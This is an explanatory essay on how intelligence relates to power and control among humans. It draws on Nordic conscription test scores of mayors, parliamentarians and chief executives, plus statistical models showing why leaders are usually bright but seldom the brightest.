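# Intelligence and power among humans: why less intelligent people often control more intelligent ones

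## What is being compared: intelligence, power and control

In the countries with the best data, politicians and chief executives score above average on intelligence tests, but many of the people who take orders from them score higher. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have each studied part of this pattern, often under different names. Whether it is puzzling depends on what we mean by intelligence and power, and on which people we compare.

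Swedish mayors are a convenient example. Sweden's municipalities run schools, child care, elderly care and local infrastructure. Together they spend about a quarter of the country's GDP and employ a fifth of its workforce. The largest party in the local governing coalition picks the mayor, who chairs the municipal board. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched politicians to the tests that the Swedish military gave to nearly every young man. They found that mayors had scored higher than the average man but lower than lawyers, doctors and academic social scientists. So when a mayor pushes through a contract against the advice of the municipality's lawyer, the lawyer probably has the higher test score. Such arrangements are common, and a research minister who last studied physics at school can set the budget of a physics laboratory.

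### What intelligence tests measure

"Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns" (Neisser et al., 1996), a report by a task force of the American Psychological Association, noted that two dozen prominent theorists had given two dozen somewhat different definitions of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test question, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as completing a visual pattern. Psychologists call what the subtests have in common the general factor, or *g*. It is roughly what people mean by intelligence as a measured quantity, and researchers also call it cognitive ability. Theorists disagree about what *g* is. Some regard it as a mere statistical regularity, others as an index of how fast the brain processes information.

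Much of the best evidence on leaders comes from tests given to military conscripts in Sweden and Finland. The Swedish tests covered inductive reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding. The Finnish test has forty questions each on words, arithmetic and visual patterns. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, by Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, uses it to study election candidates. These data are especially useful because they cover most men of a generation (about 90% in Sweden for the birth years that matter here, and about 80% in Finland), and because the men took the tests at around 18, before university or a career could affect their scores. The large disadvantage is that the data leave out almost all women.

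The tests themselves are also in some doubt. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, reviewed 33 papers and found little published evidence on how reliable the current tests are, partly because the armed forces keep the contents secret. They advise caution with any finding that rests on such scores. However, the papers they reviewed include comparisons of the Danish and Norwegian tests with the Wechsler scale, a standard civilian IQ test, which found strong correlations (0.82 and 0.72). The scores therefore look reasonably safe for comparing large groups of men, but not for interpreting small differences between individuals.

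These tests leave out a good deal of mental ability. The psychologist Robert Sternberg distinguished analytic intelligence, which the tests capture, from creative and practical intelligence, which they mostly miss. Test questions are clearly stated, include all the necessary information and have one right answer, whereas in practical life people first have to notice a problem and find the information, and several answers may work. Neisser and colleagues cite a study of people who bet on harness races, in which the most skilled used mental models with as many as seven interacting variables, and skill had no correlation with IQ. Other psychologists have criticised the research on practical intelligence, so how much the tests miss remains in dispute. But a mayor's problems look more like Sternberg's practical kind than like test questions, and "less intelligent" in this context means only "scores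 lower on tests of reasoning".

The military also rated conscripts' personalities. A psychologist interviewed each conscript for 20 to 30 minutes and gave high marks for independence, persistence, emotional stability, initiative, an outgoing character and willingness to take responsibility (Ludvigsson, Berglind and colleagues, 2022, *The Swedish military conscription register*). Economists call these traits non-cognitive ability.

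### Reading the scores

Studies of leaders report test results in several units. The basic one is the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average. IQ scales set the average at 100 and one SD at 15 points, so about 95% of people score between 70 and 130. A percentile is the percentage of people whom a given person outscores, so someone with an IQ of 115, one SD above average, is at about the 84th percentile.

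The Swedish and Finnish armed forces report scores on a nine-point scale called the stanine, which has an average of 5 and an SD of about 2. One step is therefore half an SD, or 7 to 8 IQ points. The table combines the boundaries that Dal Bó and colleagues list, the shares from Wahlkrantz and Melin, and the approximate IQ bands from *Psychosocial Functioning and Intelligence Both Partly Explain Socioeconomic Inequalities in Premature Death*, a study of about 49,000 Swedish men.

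| Stanine | Distance from the average, in SDs | Approximate IQ | Share of test takers | Percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −1.75 | below 74 | 4% | 0–4 |
| 2 | −1.75 to −1.25 | 74–81 | 7% | 4–11 |
| 3 | −1.25 to −0.75 | 82–89 | 12% | 11–23 |
| 4 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 90–95 | 17% | 23–40 |
| 5 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 96–104 | 20% | 40–60 |
| 6 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 105–110 | 17% | 60–77 |
| 7 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 111–118 | 12% | 77–89 |
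| 8 | 1.25 to 1.75 | 119–126 | 7% | 89–96 |
| 9 | above 1.75 | above 126 | 4% | 96–100 |

The stanine scale is coarse at the top. Men with IQs of 128 and 160 both get a 9, so stanines cannot show whether leaders come from the top 4% or the top 0.1%.

### Power and control

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that a person in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Richard Emerson, also a sociologist, defined it in terms of dependence, so that A has more power over B the more B needs something A can give or withhold. *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis's review of management research, defines it as having "the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". None of these definitions requires the powerful person to be more intelligent than anyone else, though expertise is one of several possible means to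 power.

Power is the ability to get other people to act as one decides. Control is power over particular people, including the ability to direct them, check their work, reward them and remove them. A newspaper owner whose editorials swing an election has power over the voters but controls only the staff.

People get this capacity from different sources. OpenStax's *13.1 Power in Interpersonal Relations*, a textbook chapter, describes the five bases of power that the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven identified in 1959: a recognised right to command, the ability to reward, the ability to punish, expert knowledge, and personal admiration. Office usually brings the right to command and some rewards and punishments, such as hiring and firing, but people lose these powers when they leave office. Wealth can buy other people's cooperation whether or not they think the owner has any right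 to command them, and it doesn't depend on holding office. Influence, meaning the ability to get one's way without office or money, depends mostly on expertise and admiration.

Intelligence presumably helps most directly with expertise. A brilliant tax lawyer may have a lot of influence over a finance minister. The claim that less intelligent people often control more intelligent ones is mainly about office and wealth.

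Control also has limits that an organisation chart doesn't show. A manager has the authority to ask a secretary to type letters but not to run personal errands, though the secretary may run them anyway. In many blue-collar workplaces, a labour contract fixes pay and promotion, which leaves the supervisor with few rewards to give. Executive assistants know a lot of confidential information, which OpenStax treats as a source of "counterpower" over their bosses. Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and one person can have the first while another has the second.

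### Three comparisons

Disputes about whether leaders are intelligent often mix up three comparisons that can have different answers. Leaders can be compared with the population they come from, with the people they direct, or with the most intelligent people who could have had the job.

Economists speak of positive selection when people who reach a position score higher on some trait, on average, than the population does. Dal Bó and colleagues found it among Swedish politicians, and Jokela and colleagues found it among Finnish ones. Positive selection is a much weaker claim than "the intelligent are in charge", because it only compares averages.

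Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the Swedish tests to study chief executives and found that the median head of a large company had outscored 83% of the male population. That corresponds to an IQ of about 114, or a stanine of 7. Suppose that such a person directs ten people drawn at random from the same population. Each of the ten has an 83% chance of scoring lower than the boss. The chance that all ten do so is 0.83 multiplied by itself ten times:

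0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

So there is an 84% chance that somebody on the team outscores the leader. With only four subordinates, this would still be more likely than not. Even a leader who outscored 99% of the population would have just over a 50% chance of having a more intelligent subordinate in a random staff of seventy.

The leader in this example outscores most of the team. On average only 1.7 of the ten score higher, and the typical subordinate scores well below the leader. That changes when the staff are a selected group. If half the members of a profession score above the leader, the chance that ten of them include nobody more intelligent is 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and the leader ranks no higher than the typical subordinate. The research minister is in this position, and perhaps so is the mayor in a meeting with the legal department. A manager whose staff come mainly from the lower half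 of the distribution is in the opposite position. How leaders compare with their subordinates therefore depends on the size of the staff and on how the staff got their jobs.

Leaders compare least favorably in intelligence with the most intelligent people available, because there are so few top positions. Adams and colleagues studied 1.3 million men. If the median large-company chief executive outscored 83% of them in cognitive ability, around 220,000 men scored higher. Most of those men never wanted to run a company, so Adams and colleagues looked for men in lower managerial careers who had a better combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height than the median large-company chief executive. They found more than 100 such men for every large-company chief executive in the data.

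The reported ratios imply roughly 140 such chief executives in all. If those jobs had gone strictly to the highest scorers on the intelligence test, all of them would have been filled from the top one in nine thousand. Actual selection is nowhere near that strict, which is unsurprising because nobody chooses chief executives by an intelligence test. Leaders are therefore more intelligent than average even though the most intelligent people are mostly not leaders, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence against the other.

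### How closely intelligence and position go together

The usual measure of how closely two things are related is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. An *r* of 1 means that one measure predicts the other perfectly, and an *r* of 0 means that the two have no straight-line relationship. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one measure that the other predicts. IQ scores and school grades correlate at about 0.5, so IQ scores predict about 25% of the variation in grades.

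Neisser and colleagues reported that among adults in the United States, IQ by itself accounted for about a quarter of the variation in social status and a sixth of the variation in income. A quarter corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which is large for social science. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the higher-status person in a random pair also has the higher IQ is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, or two-thirds when the correlation *r* is 0.5. In the other third of pairs, the less intelligent person has the higher status. Status is not the same as control over a particular person, so this is only a rough baseline. But it suggests that any society in which intelligence is one of several influences on rank will have many less intelligent people above more intelligent ones.

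Correlations also shrink inside groups that have already been through a selection. Among people who all score high, the differences in intelligence are small, so other causes of success account for more of the variation that remains. If the selected group's scores spread only *u* times as widely as the population's, and the underlying relationship is the same straight line throughout, a population correlation of *r* becomes

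*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

In a group whose scores are half as spread out as the general population's, a correlation of 0.50 falls to about 0.28. Researchers call this restriction of range and sometimes correct for it. Neisser and colleagues describe a study of 147 college students in which a measure of nerve speed correlated with intelligence at 0.26, or 0.37 after correction.

Besides the general interview, Swedish army psychologists separately scored leadership potential, but only for men with a stanine of 5 or more on the cognitive test. Dal Bó and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between the leadership and cognitive scores. The correlation for all men is probably higher, because this sample excludes roughly the bottom 40% on the cognitive test.

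Whether the corrected or uncorrected figure is the right one depends on the question. For a board choosing among five experienced executives, the low correlation inside the selected group is the useful number, because those five are the only candidates. Judging whether intelligence helped them get that far requires the figure for the whole population.

There are four possible explanations for why intelligence and power do not go together more closely. First, selectors (the people who decide who gets a position) may choose leaders for several traits at once, and the person with the best combination is rarely the one with the highest test score. Second, contests for leadership may reward confidence and talkativeness, which groups mistake for ability. Third, the ablest people may have better options than seeking office, while selectors may prefer a less able candidate they can trust to be loyal.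 Fourth, power may rest on coalitions, property and legitimacy (the shared belief that a person or office has a right to obedience), none of which comes with a high test score.

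## How intelligent politicians and chief executives are

On the Swedish conscription test, the average mayor scored about 10 IQ points above the average man, the average member of parliament about 13, and the average head of a large company between 15 and 16. These are probably the most complete direct measurements of leaders' intelligence anywhere. The leaders scored well above the population, but mostly level with or below the doctors, lawyers and engineers who might work for them. Finnish scores show a similar pattern. Estimates for American leaders are far higher, but they are inferred from the colleges the leaders attended, which predict test scores less well than they appear to.

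### Swedish politicians

Swedish parties register ordered lists of candidates before each election, with a personal identification code for every name. Dal Bó and colleagues used the lists from 1982 to 2010, which included more than 200,000 candidates, about 50,000 of whom won a seat. They used the codes to look up the conscription scores of the men born between 1951 and 1980. Earlier researchers usually had data only on the winners and judged ability by schooling or income.

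Average scores were higher at each successive step of a political career. Across six elections between 1991 and 2010, the population averaged 5.1 on the nine-point scale. Men who ran for a municipal council and lost averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Mayors were therefore 0.68 SD above the population, and members of parliament about 0.84 SD. Councillors outscored their local population in 96% of municipalities, so a few high-scoring big-city councils do not explain the pattern. The candidates whom parties placed first on their lists also scored higher, on average, than those at any lower rank.

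Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with other occupations using data from 2011. The IQ figures in the table are calculated from the population's average score of 5.1 and standard deviation of 1.9.

| Group (men, Sweden, 2011) | Cognitive score | Approximate IQ | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council candidates who lost | 5.5 | 103 | 5.5 |
| Councillors | 5.9 | 106 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 |
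| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 110 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 106 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 109 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 113 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 113 | 6.5 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 113 | 5.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 115 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 118 | 6.5 |

Mayors had the same average scores as the heads of medium-sized companies, who earned about 50% more. Members of parliament scored 6.4 in this snapshot and 6.7 in the pooled elections. Lawyers scored 6.8, so it is fair to conclude that members of parliament don't outscore lawyers, but not that they score much lower. The gap between politicians and doctors is clear with either figure.

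Coming from advantaged families, which pass on both good schooling and political connections, cannot be the only reason politicians score well, because they also outscore their own brothers. Councillors outscored the population by a little under half an SD and their brothers by 70% as much, or about 5 IQ points. The fathers of councillors came almost evenly from all parts of the income distribution, while the fathers of doctors and of large-company chief executives were much more often well off. Councillors from poor families were, if anything, more strongly selected. Those whose fathers were in the bottom quarter of earners outscored other men from such families by 0.50 SD, while the equivalent gap for those with fathers in the top quarter was 0.39 SD.

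So family privilege explains little of the difference. Swedish parties may be choosing men for arguing well or working hard rather than for intelligence itself, and men who do these things better than their brothers may also have higher test scores.

### Finnish politicians

Swedish voters mostly accept the order in which a party ranks its candidates, so the Swedish results could be due entirely to the parties. Finland is a useful test of voters' own choices because each voter has to write down the number of one candidate. Finnish parties choose who stands, but they nearly always list the names alphabetically. In municipal elections the voter typically faces 76 candidates. Some political scientists expected voters to cope badly with so many names and to choose by fame, looks or position on the list.

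Jokela and colleagues linked conscript scores to candidates in six municipal elections between 1996 and 2017. They also studied a separate sample of just under a thousand men who ran for parliament in 2007, 2011 or 2015. The table converts the raw averages into SDs above the male population average, rounded to the nearest 0.05. Leadership motivation comes from a questionnaire about how much a person likes to take charge of groups and influence people.

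| Group (men, Finland) | Verbal | Arithmetic | Visual patterns | Leadership motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal candidates who lost | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Municipal councillors | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Parliamentary candidates who lost | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Members of parliament | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Managers | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Professionals (such as lawyers, doctors and teachers) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
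| Men with a graduate degree | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Voters contributed about as much to the selection as the earlier stages did. In arithmetic, losing municipal candidates scored 0.16 SD above the population average, and winners scored another 0.17 SD above the losers. Jokela and colleagues found that selection was very similar in the two countries on the combined intelligence score, the measure most comparable with the Swedish one.

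Members of parliament scored slightly higher than the average professional on the word test and about the same on arithmetic, but lower than the average man with a graduate degree on all three tests. If most of the officials who brief them have graduate degrees, as seems likely, the typical official would score slightly higher than the typical member.

Finnish councillors scored about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly 5 IQ points, below professionals in both verbal and arithmetic reasoning. The Stockholm School of Economics, one of the researchers' universities, says in its press summary *New research* that local politicians score similarly to people in high-skill occupations. That is true only if "high-skill" includes technicians, a category that covers police officers and opticians.

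In the same summary, Jaakko Meriläinen, one of the researchers, suggests that flashy campaigns may mislead voters less than people think. The municipal results are weak evidence for this because Finnish local elections have few flashy campaigns. The median candidate in 2017 spent less than €200, and about half of surveyed voters knew their candidate personally. The parliamentary results are better evidence, though the sample is much smaller.

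Losing parliamentary candidates scored higher than the winners on the visual-pattern test. Jokela and colleagues also compared municipal candidates who were alike on the other measured traits. An extra standard deviation in arithmetic was associated with a 4.4 percentage point higher chance of election, and an extra standard deviation on visual patterns with a 2.4 point lower chance. The negative result deserves little weight because the three abilities overlap heavily. But how far politicians score above the general population clearly depends on which kind of reasoning the test emphasises.

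### Chief executives, founders and heirs

Sweden also has the best data on chief executives. Adams and colleagues followed the careers of their 1.3 million men from 2004 to 2010, and about 26,000 of them ran a company at some point, in most cases a small one. The table gives company size by total assets in Swedish kronor. One krona is worth about 13 US cents, so a large company is one with more than $1.3 billion in assets. The population averaged 5.15 on the cognitive test, with an SD of 1.93.

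| Group (men, Sweden) | Number | Cognitive score | SDs above population | Non-cognitive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, under 100 million | 21,937 | 6.02 | 0.45 | 6.14 |
| Chief executives, 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | 6.60 | 0.75 | 6.67 |
| Chief executives, 1 to 10 billion | 672 | 6.84 | 0.88 | 6.93 |
| Chief executives, over 10 billion | 148 | 7.16 | 1.04 | 7.36 |
| Finance professionals | 8,823 | 6.32 | 0.61 | 6.21 |
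| Lawyers | 6,192 | 6.66 | 0.78 | 6.13 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | 7.11 | 1.02 | 5.89 |
| Doctors | 9,384 | 7.49 | 1.21 | 6.37 |

These figures allow a rough answer to the question of how often a subordinate outscores the boss. Suppose we pick one engineer at random from the profession and one chief executive at random from the small companies. Adams and colleagues report SDs of 1.43 for the engineers and 1.65 for the chief executives. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the engineer has the higher score is

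Φ( (7.11 − 6.02) / √(1.43² + 1.65²) ) ≈ 0.69

where Φ converts a distance in SDs into a share of the bell curve. So the engineer outscores the boss more than two times out of three. For the head of a large company the same calculation gives 49%, an even contest. Real companies don't hire engineers at random, and if large companies get the better ones, their chief executives do worse than this. Large-company chief executives also scored slightly lower than doctors, lawyers and engineers who earned as much as they did.

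Chief executives vary a lot in intelligence. Of the large-company heads, 31% scored 6 or lower, compared with three-quarters of all the men in the sample. Only 17% got a 9, the score given to the top 4%. They were 1.0 to 1.1 SD above average in inductive and verbal reasoning, but only about 0.6 SD above average in spatial and technical ability. Finnish members of parliament have the same profile, with much stronger verbal than spatial ability. Perhaps this is because boards and voters can hear how well someone reasons in words but rarely see how well they solve spatial problems.

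A combination of traits distinguishes chief executives better than any single trait. Adams and colleagues combined three traits, weighting each by their estimate of how strongly it predicted becoming a chief executive: 58% for non-cognitive ability, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. On these weights, a centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points. The median chief executive of a large company is in the top 17% in intelligence and the top 5% on the combined measure.

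Five per cent of 1.3 million men is still more than 60,000. Many of them had become academics, doctors or programmers, but about 18,000 were in corporate management, including 3,610 who ran smaller companies. That is more than 100 better-endowed managers for every large-company chief executive. The ratio probably overstates the competition. Some of the 18,000 were barely 30 when the data ended and may have reached the top since, and others surely didn't want the job. Adams and colleagues doubt that preferences explain much, because these men had already chosen a career that leads towards the top post. Even if nine in ten were too young or uninterested, more than ten would remain for every position.

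Chief executives who own their company don't need a selector's approval in the way other chief executives do. Adams and colleagues counted a company as a family firm if at least two relatives were each an owner or a director. Chief executives of non-family companies averaged 6.29 on the cognitive test, outsiders running family firms 6.15, founders 5.77 and heirs 5.73. Founders and heirs were about 0.3 SD above the population, half the margin of chief executives in non-family companies. Family firms are smaller, but a similar gap remained after Adams and colleagues adjusted for company size.

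Heirs understandably score lower than hired managers, because a family that insists on a relative has few candidates. It is more surprising that founders score hardly any better than heirs, since they built the business themselves. Adams and colleagues suggest that business acumen and high trait scores need not go together, and that early experience and connections may make up for lower scores. People who hold power through ownership seem to be less strongly selected for intelligence than people appointed by a board. The evidence covers only owners who manage their companies, so passive shareholders could be different.

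### Estimates from schooling and earnings

*Investigating America's elite* (Wai, 2013) used education to estimate the intelligence of American leaders, because researchers don't have their test scores. The sample was 2,254 people: the chief executives of the Fortune 500 (the 500 largest US companies by revenue), federal judges, billionaires, senators and members of the House of Representatives. Wai listed 29 colleges whose typical student had a combined reading and mathematics score of at least 1400 out of 1600 on the SAT, a college admission test that measures general intelligence fairly well. Such a score puts a 17-year-old within the top 1% of the population. Wai inferred top-1% ability from attendance at one of these colleges, at one of a dozen leading law or business schools, or at another graduate school of the listed universities.

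By this standard, 45% of the billionaires were in the top 1%, as were 41% of the senators, 41% of the judges, 39% of the chief executives and 21% of the House members. Of the billionaires who made their money in investments, 69% had attended an elite school, compared with 23% of those who made it in food and beverages.

The figure for chief executives is hard to reconcile with the Swedish one. If their scores follow a bell curve, having 39% of them in the top 1% would require an average IQ of about 130, while the Swedish average was about 116. Adams and colleagues point out the conflict and note that Fortune 500 companies are larger than Swedish ones. But size cannot explain much of the difference. The largest group of Swedish companies had, on average, more than two thousand times the assets of the smallest group, and their chief executives scored 0.6 SD higher. At that rate, chief executives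 of companies ten times larger would score less than 3 IQ points higher.

The proxy is the more likely explanation. At a college with a median score of 1400, half the students scored lower. Wai acknowledges that colleges admit athletes and the children of alumni with weaker scores, but some very able people choose a less selective college because it is cheaper or nearer home, and Wai expects the two errors to roughly cancel out. There is no particular reason to expect this, because future chief executives and senators are not a random sample of an elite college's students. The children of wealthy alumni may well be over-represented among them.

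A more basic problem is that an elite college might itself help people into powerful positions, through its name and the friends they make there. If boards chose Harvard graduates for their connections and ignored intelligence, Harvard's share of chief executives would be high, and anyone using Wai's method would conclude that boards were choosing the top 1% in ability. Dal Bó and colleagues similarly argue that a politician's degree is a poor marker of ability if getting into university reflects belonging to an elite.

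Schooling is only a moderate guide to test scores. Among Swedish men, years of education correlated with the cognitive score at 0.51, so schooling predicts about a quarter of the variation in scores. *The reliability and validity of the Danish Draft Board Cognitive Ability Test* reports a correlation of about 0.5 for Denmark, stable over two decades. In Norway the link has apparently weakened. One explanation, according to PsyPost's *Norwegian study reveals weakening link between education and cognitive ability* (2023), is that as education expanded, long schooling became easier to get regardless of ability. Another is that the Norwegian test, unchanged since the early 1950s, has become less valid.

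The newer studies from outside Sweden and Finland have the same weakness. Dahlgaard and Pedersen (2024), in *Inclusive Meritocracy*, covered every candidate in Danish local and national elections from 1990 to 2015. They measured ability by education and by an earnings score, which is the part of a person's income that age, education, type of work and similar facts don't predict. They assume that an estate agent who earns more than similar estate agents is probably better at the job. Candidates scored higher than the population on both measures, and winners scored higher than losers, but the pattern held only partially when politicians were compared with their siblings. Dahlgaard and Pedersen also summarise work by Thompson and colleagues on the US Congress of the mid-20th century and by Bhusal and colleagues on Nepal, which found that politicians had more education and higher incomes than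 the population.

These results show that politicians tend to be successful people, but they are much weaker evidence about intelligence. In Sweden, where researchers can check, the earnings score correlated with the cognitive score at only 0.17, which means it predicts about 3% of the variation in intelligence. That is too little to tell whether Nepalese or American politicians are intelligent.

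The Danish study casts some doubt on the assumption that tougher competition for office produces abler politicians. Dal Bó and colleagues found stronger selection in municipalities with closer elections, and Jokela and colleagues found it in larger municipalities and parties, but places with more competition differ from other places in many ways. In 2007 a reform cut the number of Danish municipalities from 271 to 98 and the number of council seats by nearly half, while the population stayed the same. Dahlgaard and Pedersen compared merged municipalities with those the reform left alone and found no effect on the ability of politicians. This is better evidence on cause and effect than the Nordic correlations because they could compare the same places before and after the reform. A large limitation is that they measured ability by education and earnings, not test scores.

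### What the test scores leave out

The most obvious gap in the evidence is that no women took the test, though they made up 42% of Swedish members of parliament and 25% of mayors in the years that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled. Indirect evidence suggests that female politicians are no less selected than male ones. On the earnings score, Swedish women in politics were at least as far above other women as the men were above other men, and more so in the higher offices. Jokela and colleagues found that Finnish women in politics were positively selected on income and education. There is almost no evidence on women in business. Wai found that 59% of female Fortune 500 chief executives had attended an elite school, compared with 38% of the men, and inferred that women had to be smarter to reach the top. But there were only 17 women, so two or three different appointments could have removed most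 of the difference.

A test taken at 18 is also weak evidence of a leader's mental ability at 70. The oldest men in both Swedish studies were born in 1951 and were about 60 when the data ended, whereas the US senators in Wai's sample averaged about 61 and the oldest was 88. Conscript scores show how able future leaders were when young, but they cannot detect later decline. *Cognitive decline and political leadership* proposes cognitive assessments for politicians, particularly candidates, to address that problem.

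Measurement error makes the gaps in test scores look smaller but doesn't change the order of the occupations. When Danish men took their draft test twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.77, so a single score is a fairly noisy measure of one man. Most of that noise cancels out in an average over hundreds of mayors. But it also widens the spread of scores in the population, which makes every gap smaller when expressed in SDs. Dividing by the square root of the reliability corrects for this. If the Swedish test is about as reliable as the Danish one, the gap for members of parliament rises from 0.84 to 0.84 / √0.77 ≈ 0.96 SD, and the gap for doctors rises in the same proportion. Unwilling conscripts might also not try on the test, but Danish men with a more favourable attitude to being called up did not score higher.

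The largest uncertainty is about other countries and higher offices. Sweden and Finland are rich, stable democracies with good public schools, little corruption and cheap election campaigns. Adams and colleagues doubt that chief executives elsewhere are very different, because Sweden has more world-class companies per head than the United States or Britain and probably chooses their leaders as carefully. That is plausible for large companies in rich countries, although their data leave out banks and insurers. It is much less plausible for governments. A ruler who appoints relatives and old comrades chooses very differently from a Swedish party that ranks its members, and no comparable test data exist for the officials of any autocracy. These studies also don't report separately on prime ministers or presidents, of whom a country has only a few in a generation.

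## The view that leaders are chosen for several traits at once

If intelligence is only one of several reasons people get power, leaders will usually be bright but seldom the brightest. This would happen even if nobody held intelligence against a candidate or mistook confidence for ability. This is the simplest of the four explanations, so the others are worth adding only where it doesn't fit the evidence.

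### A worked example

A hypothetical society of a million people fills its 1,000 positions of power strictly in order of suitability. "Suitability" here means whatever decides who gets these positions, which could include energy, social skill, ambition, contacts and luck. It follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.4 with intelligence, which is a reasonable guess because the Swedish army's leadership and cognitive scores had a correlation of 0.34.

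The leaders are the top 0.1% in suitability, which on a bell curve means everyone more than 3.09 SDs above the average. Their own average is 3.37 SDs. Multiplying by the correlation gives their average intelligence:

0.4 × 3.37 ≈ 1.35 SDs, or an IQ of about 120

Leaders also vary in intelligence nearly as much as everyone else does. About 70 of the 1,000 are below the population average.

About 1,350 people in this society have an IQ above 145, which is more than 3 SDs above average. About 37 of them lead. That is 2.7%, compared with 0.1% of the whole population, so their intelligence has made them about 27 times as likely to lead as the average person. The other 1,313 live under leaders who are nearly all less intelligent than they are, and they might well conclude, mistakenly, that the society is biased against intelligent people.

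The table shows what happens if intelligence matters less or more.

| Correlation between suitability and intelligence | Leaders' average IQ | Leaders below average intelligence | Leaders among the 1,350 | Their chance of leading, compared with the average person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 110 | about 250 | about 9 | 6.6 times |
| 0.4 | 120 | about 70 | about 37 | 27 times |
| 0.6 | 130 | about 6 | about 115 | 85 times |

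A correlation of 0.6 would be very high for a single trait, and even then more than nine in ten of the most intelligent people would not lead. Some of them would not lead under any system, because they outnumber the leadership positions.

### Why the extremes are usually different people

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) explains why the people who are most extreme on one trait are rarely the most extreme on another, even when the two traits are correlated. The best tennis players serve fast, for example, but the fastest serves come from other good players.

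Lewis thinks hidden trade-offs, where too much of a useful trait does harm, are common but doubts that one exists every time the extremes diverge. Very tall basketball players may be clumsy, for example, and extreme intelligence may make people hard to follow. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, a later essay on the same effect, uses grip strength and arm strength as an example. They are strongly correlated, and it is hard to see how a strong arm could weaken the grip, but the person with the strongest arm still doesn't have the strongest grip.

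Lewis's own explanation is that the larger number of people at a slightly lower level of intelligence gives that group more chances to include someone exceptional in another trait. In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. For every ten people more than 4 SDs above average in intelligence, a bell curve has about 430 who are more than 3 SDs above. The most conscientious of the ten is typically about 1.5 SDs above average, and the most conscientious of the 430 is about 3 SDs above. Adding the two traits gives roughly 5.5 for the best of the ten and 6 for the best of the 430. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, although the ten are richer on average.

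*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an essay on the statistics of extremes, uses simulations to estimate how often the top scorer on one trait is also the top scorer on another. In a group of ten people, the two traits must correlate at about 0.78 for this to have an even chance of happening. In a group of a hundred, they must correlate at 0.91. Among a million people, it is nearly impossible for the same person to come top on both, even at a correlation of 0.95. Any realistic correlation between intelligence and suitability for leadership is far below these figures, so we should expect the most intelligent person in a country not to run it.

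These results depend on the traits following bell curves, and a reader of Lewis's essay cautioned that other kinds of data might behave differently. They also depend on strengths adding up, so that a candidate can make up for a lower test score with more energy or charm. If a position had a strict minimum for every trait, a brilliant candidate who fell short on any other trait would have no chance.

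### What a leader's average score can show

People often conclude from leaders' modest scores that intelligence matters little for leading. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make this argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, which discusses whether AI systems would be good at long-term strategy and uses the Swedish scores as evidence about people. They write that if the ability to process information were key to running companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in that ability, about 3 SDs above average. The Swedish leaders scored far below that level.

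A trait can be very important and still fail this test. In the worked example, the 1,000 leaders would average 3 SDs above the mean in intelligence only if its correlation with suitability were 3 / 3.37 ≈ 0.89. Intelligence would then account for about 79% of the variation in suitability, leaving only about a fifth for character, ambition, health, family and luck combined.

Barak and Edelman consider whether companies choose badly and would gain from hiring more intelligent chief executives, and find this implausible given how much companies pay. But the inference fails even if boards choose perfectly. In the example, the society always picks the most suitable people, and their average IQ is still only 120.

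Basketball has the same pattern with height, which clearly helps players. The average player in the NBA, the top American league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, and thousands of taller American men don't play in it. Yet extra height keeps helping above that average. Marginal Revolution's *What percentage of 7-footers are in the NBA* (2012) quotes an estimate that an American man between 6'6" and 6'8" has a 0.07% chance of being an NBA player, while a man of seven feet or more has a 17% chance. The second figure is a rough extrapolation, because no survey counts men that tall, but even if it is several times too high, the extra inches are a huge advantage. The average NBA player is well under seven feet because so few men are that tall.

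The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Studies are showing that IQ doesn’t guarantee wealth*, uses the Swedish chief executives' average to argue that employers shouldn't obsess over how smart applicants are. This is sound advice against hiring on one trait alone, but it doesn't imply that an employer can ignore intelligence when two applicants are otherwise equal. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, observes that physicists don't run the world and suggests that extreme power may be even less correlated with abstract reasoning than with height. The observation about physicists is true but would hold under any correlation in the table. The suggestion about height is wrong for chief executives, at least in Sweden, where the median head of a large company outscored 83% of men on the cognitive test and was taller than 74% of them. Patel had presidents and dictators in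 mind, however, and nobody has test scores for enough of them to check the suggestion.

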